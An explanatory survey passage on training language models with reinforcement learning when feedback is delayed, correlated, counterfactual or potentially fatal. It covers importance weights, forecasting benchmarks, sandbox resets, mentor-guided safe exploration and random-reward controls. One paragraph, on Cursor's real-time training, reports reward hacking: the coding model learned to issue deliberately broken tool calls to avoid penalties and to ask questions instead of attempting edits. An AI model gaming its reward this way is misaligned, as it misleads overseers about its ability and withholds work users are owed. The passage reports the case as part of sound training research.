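Delay does much less harm when the odds are fixed. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarizes theory showing that, with fixed odds, the loss added by delay depends on how many results are outstanding but not on the length of the run. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the added loss grows with the length of the run. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that learning from results is impossible if the world changes about as fast as they arrive, because each result is already obsolete when it comes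 in.

### Results from an earlier policy

While the trainer waits, the policy usually changes too. The policy gradient averages over actions drawn from the current policy, but the late results belong to actions drawn from an older one. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference. If $\mu$ is the old policy, each result gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)},$$

and the average over the old policy's actions is then

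$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,Q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \nabla_\theta J.$$

The old probabilities cancel, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. But $Q$ still describes the world at the time of the decision. Importance weights correct for a change in the policy but not for a change in the buyers.

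The weights also add noise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the *effective sample size*,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted results that would give the same precision. If the seller's policy has gone from making the sound offer 50% of the time to 90%, old sound offers get a weight of 1.8 and old unsound ones 0.2. A hundred old results are then worth about 61. If the policy started at 10%, the weights are 9 and 0.11, and a hundred results are worth about 12.

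In a long episode, the weight is the product of the weights for all the steps, so small changes compound. Suppose the policy has moved only from 50% to 55%. The weights for a single offer are 1.1 and 0.9, and their average square is 1.01. For an episode of 100 offers, the average squared weight is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, so old episodes are worth a little over a third as much as new ones. For 1,000 offers, it is about 21,000, and a few episodes with enormous weights would dominate almost any archive. A language model's reply can easily contain 1,000 tokens, each with its own weight.

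Huang and colleagues observed this in *asynchronous* training, which saves time by letting a slightly older copy of the model generate replies while the trainer updates the current one. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using replies from copies up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, and accuracy then dropped sharply, even though they had capped the importance weights at 8. The problems had fixed answers, so changes in the world can't explain the drop in accuracy.

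Their remedy makes the step size proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so a batch with a quarter of the effective sample size gets half the step. It also adjusts the minimum-variance baseline for the weights. In a longer task with tools, this method took about 42 hours to match the best accuracy that training on fresh replies reached in 105. Other methods cap large weights or discard the replies that have them, which reduces the noise but adds bias. All of these methods need the old policy's probabilities, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) warns that the required version of the policy may no longer be available. A trainer who expects results months later should record the probability of each action when the policy takes it.

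Training a forecaster often doesn't require importance weights. A forecast normally doesn't affect the event, so once the event has settled, the trainer can give the current model the old question with the news available when it was first asked, then score the new forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an environment for this, built from 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. Replaying old questions solves the stale-policy problem, but the events still come from the past, when the world may have been different.

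### A thousand decisions in one boom

Results from the same period often share some of their luck. If every pair of results has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains in a study of human ratings. The $n$ results are therefore worth only $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand sales during one economic boom tell the seller as much about average demand as five independent sales would, and ten thousand sales would add almost nothing.

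If the boom raises sales of both offers equally, comparing them within the boom removes the shared luck, just as a baseline does. The comparison fails when the boom favors one offer. Suppose a risky trading strategy earns 0.1 more per trade than a cautious one in booms and 0.3 less in slumps, and 70% of periods are booms. The risky strategy is worse by 0.02 per trade on average, but a thousand trades from one boom will make it look clearly better. Even if the trainer could measure the difference perfectly in each period, they would need about 230 independent periods to identify the better strategy with a 5% chance of error.

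A single election can have the same effect on forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that answers questions about American politics in 2025 as of September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster that assumes one candidate will win does extremely well if that candidate wins, and may beat an honest forecaster that allows for both results. Training on these questions would reward the same lucky assumption many times. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, each with a different forecast date, so that the election affects only one of them.

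Forecasts of one event share its outcome even when they are made on different dates. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast each event on several dates, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, probably because the model could practice with different amounts of evidence. On 230 later events, the best version of the model improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. The score here adds up the errors over all possible answers, and dividing the probability equally between them scored 0.771. To estimate the uncertainty in these scores, the researchers resampled whole events instead of treating each forecast as independent.

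### Training in date order

In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in chronological order. They avoided repeated passes because the model overfitted badly when it saw questions again after learning their outcomes.

Training on shuffled questions can leak information even in a single pass. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. Sorting by date prevents this, but the model has then already learned from events up to shortly before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

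The order of training questions may matter less than these arguments imply. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles and found no notable difference between date order and random order. Their validation set had only 207 questions, so they could have missed a small difference. Date order takes no extra work, and when the world is changing, it also means the final updates come from the most recent conditions.

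The dates of the test questions matter more. Every test forecast should come after the last training outcome, as it did in the Polymarket study. Separating the forecast dates does not guarantee this. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained on forecasts dated up to January 30, 2025 and tested on forecasts from February 1 onward. The questions took days to weeks to settle, so some training outcomes may have come after the first test forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* avoids this overlap by excluding any event that was open across the boundary between the training and test periods.

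*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends *walk-forward* tests for trading systems. The trainer fits the system to data up to one date, tests it on the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats. The survey also recommends separate tests under different market conditions and an embargo, a gap between the training and test periods that gives training outcomes time to settle.

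### Faster signals

A trainer can shorten the delay by rewarding an early signal that predicts the final result. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this approach. The first, *surrogacy*, is that once we know the early signal, knowing which action was chosen would not improve our prediction of the final result. The second, *comparability*, is that the link between signal and result is the same now as in the data used to estimate it.

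The exaggerated offer from an earlier section violates surrogacy, because its buyers return the product more often. Suppose past customers kept 90% of what they ordered. A model fitted to their records would predict that 63% of potential buyers will order and keep the product after the exaggerated offer, and 54% after the sound one. The true figures are 50% and 60%, so the model would favor the wrong offer. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), most participants in an industry workshop did not consider them a prevalent concern, though the size of an effect could change enough over time to alter the decision.

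A changing world can make late results hard to compare. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Delayed Bandits* that early signals can reduce regret if their link to the final result is stable and there are fewer possible signals than steps of delay. If the link can change arbitrarily, the signals don't improve worst-case regret.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify system that uses early signals to estimate the delayed reward for recommending a podcast, which is the listener's engagement over the next 60 days. The system starts with a range of plausible values for each new show, based on the histories of older shows, and narrows the range as daily listening data come in. To choose a recommendation, it draws a random value from each show's range and picks the show with the highest, so it continues to try shows whose value is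 still uncertain. The method did better than either waiting for the full reward or optimizing short-term signals, and Spotify now uses the idea in production.

The code editor Cursor has an easier problem because its users usually respond within an hour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model trained on these responses, with a new version that can be released every five hours. This keeps nearly all the data on-policy, though the signal is noisy enough to require large batches. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

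Fast rewards also gave the model more to exploit. The trainers at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The trainers corrected both rewards. They expect feedback to become slower as the model takes on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

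## Decisions that cannot be replayed

A company that buys a rival sees how the purchase turned out, but not how the company would have done without it. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes one drug doesn't see how the same patient would have responded to another. A trainer can still learn from such decisions by comparing different situations, as long as they are alike in the relevant ways. But this isn't guaranteed to work when a single mistake can end the learning.

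### The result nobody sees

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the result in situation $i$ if the decision-maker acts and $Y_i(0)$ the result if they don't. The effect of acting is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, but we only ever observe one of the two terms. The other is the *counterfactual*, and because it is always missing, no amount of data reveals the effect of a single decision. An average effect is easier to find. If a coin flip determines who acts, the two groups differ only by chance, and

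$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{acted}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{did not act}] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

A clinical trial works this way. Each patient gets one treatment, and the trial compares patients with each other.

GRPO and RLOO instead compare several attempts from the same starting point. With a single attempt, the GRPO average equals that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is always zero. RLOO has no other attempts to average. Sampling more answers doesn't help if each has to be carried out to earn a reward. A model can write eight recommendations about a merger, but the company can follow only one. It can't try another from the same position the next year, because the first decision will have changed the company.

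### Sandboxes that a trainer can reset

Most training of language-model agents avoids this problem because the tasks exist only in software. Each attempt runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the files, programs or database that the agent works on. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves such copies partway through an attempt and reuses them. The system returns a stored result for a command only if an earlier attempt ran exactly the same sequence of state-changing commands. Otherwise, it copies the sandbox from the last matching point, if it saved one there, and continues. In tests, up to 70% of commands matched a stored sequence.

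A faithful copy must include more than files. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) saves the model's text, the file system and the running programs as they were at the same moment. Its guarantee covers only sandboxes that block changes to anything outside them. A snapshot cannot undo an email the agent has sent or a contract it has signed.

Resets also allow an attempt to restart from the middle, as an earlier section described. The method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts a failed solution just before either a random step or the step that the model itself identifies as the first error.

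Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, study a case between a sandbox and the real world. A model working as an office assistant completes each task once and gets one evaluation from the user. Its computer can save the starting files, so the model later retries the task on copies of them. The model itself scores these attempts, which no user sees, using criteria based on the user's one evaluation.

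Training then compares only the self-scored attempts with each other. If the model scored more generously than the user, mixing the two kinds of score would make the real attempt look worse than it was. This method improved performance more than the alternatives on both office and research tasks, although another model played the user. Extra attempts help when they produce better solutions more often than the self-scoring picks the wrong one. The approach suits a spreadsheet, which can be copied exactly, but is harder to apply to a product launch, because the copy would have to include the customers.

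### Pooling decisions that share features

The main remedy is to pool decisions from different situations. If the sound option succeeds 60% of the time and the unsound one 50%, and this gap is the same in every situation, about 270 decisions are enough to find the better option with a 5% chance of error, even if no situation occurs twice. A company that makes five acquisitions a year would need about 54 years to make that many, so it would have to learn from other companies' acquisitions too.

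If the decisions fall into 50 kinds, and the gap in one kind can't be used to estimate the gap in another, each kind needs its own 270 decisions, or 13,500 in all.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the gap averages 0.1 across kinds, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. An estimate of one kind's gap from its own $n$ decisions, split evenly between the two options, has a variance of about $0.98/n$. The average over all kinds, if it is based on plenty of data, has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$ as an estimate of that kind's gap. The average is therefore more accurate until $n$ reaches $0.98/\tau^2$, which is about 390 decisions if $\tau$ is 0.05 and 98 if it is 0.1.

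The best estimate combines the two and gives the kind's own records a weight of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0.98/n}.$$

With 20 decisions of one kind and a $\tau$ of 0.05, this weight is only 5%. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the common answer will still be wrong for about 2% of kinds when $\tau$ is 0.05, and for 16% when $\tau$ is 0.1.

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so it automatically pools what it learns across situations, though not always sensibly. *OLIVIA* (2026) describes a simple form of this pooling for agents that choose from a list of actions. The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small decision layer on top. The agent gets feedback only for the action it chose, but that feedback helps when a closely related choice comes up later.

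Pooling doesn't require every situation to have the same chance of success, as long as the choice of action doesn't depend on that chance. Take the earlier example in which keen buyers accept the two offers 80% and 70% of the time and reluctant buyers accept them 40% and 30% of the time. Suppose a salesperson saves the sound offer for difficult customers, making it to 80% of reluctant buyers but only 20% of keen ones. If the two groups are equally large, the records will show these success rates:

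| | Keen buyers | Reluctant buyers | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound offer | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Unsound offer | 70% | 30% | 62% |

The unsound offer is worse for both groups but looks 14 points better overall, and more records of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise. A trainer who knows which buyers were keen can compare the offers within each group. The trainer can't do this if the salesperson judged keenness from a tone of voice that nobody recorded, as with the hurried customers in an earlier section.

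Mergers and medical treatments are especially prone to this problem because executives pursue deals that already look promising, and doctors often reserve aggressive treatments for the sickest patients.

### Randomizing on purpose

Recording the probability of each choice can solve the salesperson's problem even if nobody records the reason for it. If we divide each result by the probability of the offer that the buyer received, as in the importance weighting of the last section, the sound offer's estimated success rate becomes

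$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2} + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8} = 0.6,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.5 for the unsound offer. The uneven probabilities do add noise. With a baseline of 0.55, the seller needs about 420 decisions for a 5% error, compared with about 270 when a fair coin chooses the offer.

A language model already chooses at random when it samples a reply, so the trainer can record these probabilities without extra work. But they must be the probabilities of the actions the company actually takes. If a manager reviews the model's recommendations and rejects some, the chance that the company takes an action is no longer the chance that the model recommended it. The manager's reasons can then bias the comparison, just as the salesperson's did.

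Randomization also means sometimes choosing an option that seems worse. Suppose the seller uses one offer for 95% of buyers and tests the other on 5%. The seller then needs about 1,400 buyers to find the better offer with a 5% chance of error, compared with 270 for an even split. If the usual offer is better, the seller loses about seven sales during the test, compared with 13 for an even split. If it is worse, the seller loses about 130 sales before finding out.

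Few boards would decide at random whether to pursue a merger they believed in. A company might randomize when it is nearly indifferent between two options, but it would then learn only about close calls, and the results might not apply to decisions that seemed obvious.

### Baselines for single attempts

A baseline doesn't have to come from other attempts at the same task. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, make one attempt at a time and keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt. The estimate is $\hat v = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count past successes and failures. After a result $r$ of 1 or 0, the counts change to

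$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r).$$

The factor $\rho$ is between 0.875 and 0.96 and is lower when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at the prompt. The estimate therefore reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 results. The advantage is $r$ minus the estimate from before the update, so the baseline adds no bias. Xu and Ding then normalize the advantages over the whole batch. This avoids most of the distortion from dividing by the spread of a small group, because one result has little effect on the spread of a large batch.

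On five sets of competition problems, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way gave the right answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The difference was larger when the researchers took the most common of 32 answers, which was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 60.4%. However, the method starts with eight attempts at every prompt and returns to the same prompts throughout training, and neither is possible with a merger. Without the initial attempts, training was unstable at first and ended at a lower level.

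A learned value model can supply a baseline for a situation it has never seen. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a 30-billion-parameter model with a single attempt per prompt. The trained model scored 97.3% on a mathematics competition, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same safeguards against outdated data. With the average of each prompt's last eight rewards as the baseline instead, the score was 79.8%, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

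Hou and colleagues also simulated users whose preferred writing style changed during training. The value model recovered from each change faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preferences.

The value model is a second large network, which roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Hou and colleagues found that it also needed extensive training in advance, two updates for every update of the policy, and frozen attention layers to keep it stable. In their mathematics tests, a checker graded every answer, which gave the value model plenty of reliable results. A few hundred mergers, whose results depend partly on luck, would teach it far less. Even an accurate value model doesn't show what would have happened under the rejected option.

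### Simulators and old records

A simulator can show the results of both the choice that was made and the alternative. It can also repeat the same random events in every attempt, which Sakib notes is impossible when the trainer can't control the randomness. But the simulator has to predict correctly what would have happened under the alternative.

Timor and colleagues bound how far a policy's return in a learned simulator can be from its real return. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the simulator's largest error in predicting a reward and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ its largest error in predicting the next state. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ measure how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes. If nothing happens by chance and $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, the difference in return is at most

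$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 can change the return by up to 0.1. If $L_r$ is 1 and $L_\pi$ is 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the next state can change the return by up to 0.42 when $L_f$ is 0.5 and by up to 2.5 when $L_f$ is 0.7. The limit rises because a larger $L_f$ makes each error carry over more strongly into later steps. In 525 tests, the upper bound was typically about 65 times the actual difference.

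People are the hardest part of a simulation to get right. In their account of training Cursor's coding model, Jackson and colleagues write that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Simulating a market presents the same difficulty. If past executives never attempted a certain kind of merger, a simulator fitted to their records can only extrapolate from other kinds.

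Replaying historical decisions requires no simulator but leaves most of the records unused. Unlike a forecast, an action affects the result, so a past result applies only if the new policy would have made the same choice. If a company chose between two offers by flipping a fair coin, a new policy that always makes one of them can use about half of the records. A language model that writes its own offers will almost never reproduce an old one word for word. Some results are missing altogether, such as whether the applicants a bank rejected would have repaid their loans.

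### Learning from live users

Pooling decisions works best when they are frequent, low-stakes and similar. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and either shows a suggestion or stays silent. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each request comes from a different moment in someone's work, and the user responds only to the suggestion they see.

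In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show it only if $p$ is above 25%. This design removes part of the counterfactual problem, because the reward for silence is always zero and the trainer doesn't have to estimate it. For suggestions that users accept 30% of the time, about 230 trials are enough to tell whether showing them is better than silence, with a 5% chance of error. At 26%, it takes about 5,200.

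The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The team updates the model using ordinary policy gradient, and the model tries each request only once. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 33 million arrive in two hours, so the luck in individual responses largely averages out.

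The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Advertisers can get closer to a true comparison, because thousands of people see the same advertisement. The training data in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* came from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The team trained a scoring model on these texts to predict which wording would get more clicks per view. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that they give a much noisier signal. Using clicks reduces the effect of luck but may favor texts that attract clicks without leading to sales.

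In a test, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either the new model or one that had only imitated selected advertisements. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view and created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Even with this many advertisers, the reported p-value of 0.03 implies that the true increase in clicks per view could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%.

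### When one mistake ends the learning

All these methods assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes what happens when the learner can enter a *trap*, a state after which its losses keep growing in proportion to time, whatever it does next. Suppose one action earns 1 per step for as long as the learner keeps choosing it, another leads permanently to a state that earns 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which.

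No learning rule can do well in both possible worlds. If the rule picks the first action with probability $q$ on its first move, its expected loss over $T$ steps is at least $(1-q)T$ when the first action is safe and at least $qT$ when it is the trap. One of these bounds is at least $T/2$. Trying either action once would reveal which world the agent is in, but if that action is the trap, the agent can no longer use the information.

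Exploration makes traps more dangerous. Earlier sections recommended that an agent keep trying options that currently look bad, but an agent that takes a fatal action 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of surviving 300 decisions. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The usual guarantees avoid this problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that some assume the learner can recover from any error or that the environment resets. Others compare the learner only with the best policy from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has ruined itself can still score perfectly from then on, because its actions no longer make any difference.

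One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to ask someone who already knows how to avoid them. In Kosoy's method, the agent acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets an advisor choose. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least occasionally. When the agent's time horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on total loss grows only eightfold and the number of requests for help about twofold. This result covers only a limited number of possible environments, each with a limited number of situations.

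Real situations rarely repeat exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open whether an agent with a single attempt and irreversible actions could both earn high rewards and gradually stop needing help. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can, even with infinitely many situations. Their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. This is another form of pooling, and the proof assumes that lessons transfer reliably between sufficiently similar situations.

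The guarantee weakens as situations differ in more ways. With $n$ dimensions of difference, the bound on total loss grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on average loss per decision falls to about 3% of its initial level after a million decisions when $n$ is 1, but only to about 53% when $n$ is 10. Mergers probably differ in more than ten ways that matter, and any one company makes far fewer than a million of them.

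The choice of mentor also matters. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a guarantee for an agent whose mentor explores on its behalf, even if the mentor isn't close to optimal. But the agent is only as safe as the mentor's exploration, so the paper recommends a pilot as a mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Plaut and colleagues measure loss against the mentor's own performance, so an agent trained by an experienced executive who habitually overpays for acquisitions could meet their guarantee and still overpay.

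## Checking whether a training run learned signal or noise

A model's test scores can rise during training even when its rewards carry no information, so a rising score is weak evidence of good judgment. Four tests can give better evidence: training with random rewards, which needs no real outcomes; measuring how well separate batches agree; repeating the training with new outcomes; and testing the model on problems with known odds.

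### Training on coin flips

Suppose the trainer ignores the results and flips a coin to reward each reply with 1 or 0. Every policy then has the same expected return, 0.5. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reply, it drops out of the average update as a baseline does, and the true gradient is zero.

When rewards are assigned by coin flip, a single run will still shift, because each batch favors some replies by chance. With an unbiased method, these shifts average out across runs, so if many runs consistently shift in the same direction, the algorithm must be causing it.

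Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran this control with four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that fits changes in two replies' log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards. Both methods improved the model when the rewards were correct. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Those two GRPO runs don't show a consistent bias, but in a simpler experiment with two options of equal value, GRPO came to favor the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

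In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What training rewarded | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Coin flips | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

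Coin flips therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from them or got worse.

Much of the Qwen model's gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least produce larger gains than better prompting does.

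### How clipping can move a model without a signal

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of replies, and *clipping* limits how far those updates can change a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With a clipping range of 20%, a token with a positive advantage gets no further updates once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

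With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still affect the update, so on average it pushes the token's probability back down. Below 0.8, only positive advantages do, so on average it pushes the probability back up.

These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits that token's increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model may therefore concentrate on what it already tends to write. In their tests, coin-flip rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, though some unclipped runs improved by chance.

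Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite, that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. Such a small contribution could still matter, because the rest of the update averages to zero while clipping pushes consistently in one direction.

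They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which give fewer wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. But by their own formula, random rewards cancel the entire average advantage of right answers, however strong the model. Giving fewer wrong answers could explain why strong models have steadier runs, but not why they improve on average.

Other explanations concern what the model knew before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the Qwen gains to memorized answers. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the model assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers.

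Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the choice of prompts matters too. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts helped the Qwen model but cut an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. With a broad set of prompts, OLMo 3 got worse at everything they tested. They conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do, which helps only if the model was already likely to be right.

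Memorized answers can't fully explain gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, and random rewards still raised one saved version of OLMo 2 from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four hardly changed on average.

Random movement in a model's weights can produce an average gain like this, because a model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. Across twelve saved versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

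Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the effect to clipping and recommends random rewards as a routine control. But a single control run isn't enough. The eight runs above imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, so even their average is uncertain by about 10 points.

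An algorithm can pass this test and still be unsuitable for forecasting. When rewards don't depend on the forecast, advantages average to zero even after division by the group's standard deviation. The test therefore can't detect the overconfidence this division causes.

A better control for forecasters is to shuffle the results, so that each question gets another question's result, and then score the forecasts as usual. The shuffled results carry no information about individual questions, so the best forecast for every question is the overall share of events that happened. If that share is 27%, an unbiased method should move every forecast toward 27%, whereas standard GRPO would push them toward 0%.

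### Comparing gradients from separate batches

Even an unbiased algorithm learns slowly if luck dominates its updates. To measure this, the trainer can freeze the policy, collect $N$ separate batches, and compute a gradient $g_k$ from each without applying it. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) estimates the noise $\hat V$ and the squared signal $\hat S^2$ from these gradients and their average $\bar g$:

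$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert^2, \qquad \hat S^2 = \lVert \bar g\rVert^2 - \frac{\hat V}{N}.$$

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is $\hat S/\sqrt{\hat V}$, or zero if $\hat S^2$ is negative. The correction $\hat V/N$ is needed because the average of a few random gradients is rarely zero, even when there is no signal.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and four batches give the gradients (3, 1), (−1, 2), (2, −2) and (0, 3). Their average is (1, 1), which has squared length 2. The squared distances of the four gradients from the average are 4, 5, 10 and 5, so $\hat V$ is 24/3 = 8 and the correction is 8/4 = 2. The estimated signal is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, even though the average seems to show that both weights should increase.

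A quicker check is the cosine similarity of two batch gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In a large model, its average is roughly

$$c \approx \frac{S^2}{S^2+V},$$

where $V$ is the noise in one batch. If $c$ is 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5. Each batch gradient then has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 ($\sqrt{0.2}$) with the average over all possible batches, and raising this to 0.9 would take batches about 17 times as large. *h1* (2025) rewrites the earlier inequality for a single update in terms of signal and noise. For an unbiased gradient, the largest step guaranteed to help on average is $c$ times the limit without noise, or a fifth of it here.

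These estimates need many samples. In *GradAlign* (2026), the correlation between gradient-similarity scores from two independent sets of replies rose from only 0.30 with 32 replies per problem to 0.79 with 512. The batches must also contain separate outcomes, not just new replies. If two batches contain forecasts of the same events, they will agree too well because they share the same luck.

The ratio of noise to signal in the gradient estimate can change greatly during training. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) calculated it exactly for simple control problems. The ratio usually rose as the policy approached the best one. In one problem, a single noisy step near the optimum made the policy collapse. A larger batch delayed the collapse, but only exact gradients prevented it.

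The seller's updates also become less reliable near the end of training. With the average return as the baseline, the number of episodes needed rises from 265 when the policy makes the sound offer half the time to about 770 at 90% and about 7,100 at 99%. It is also high, at about 6,800, when the policy makes the sound offer only 1% of the time. A low ratio late in training may therefore mean either that the policy has finished learning or that it is stuck on the worse option.

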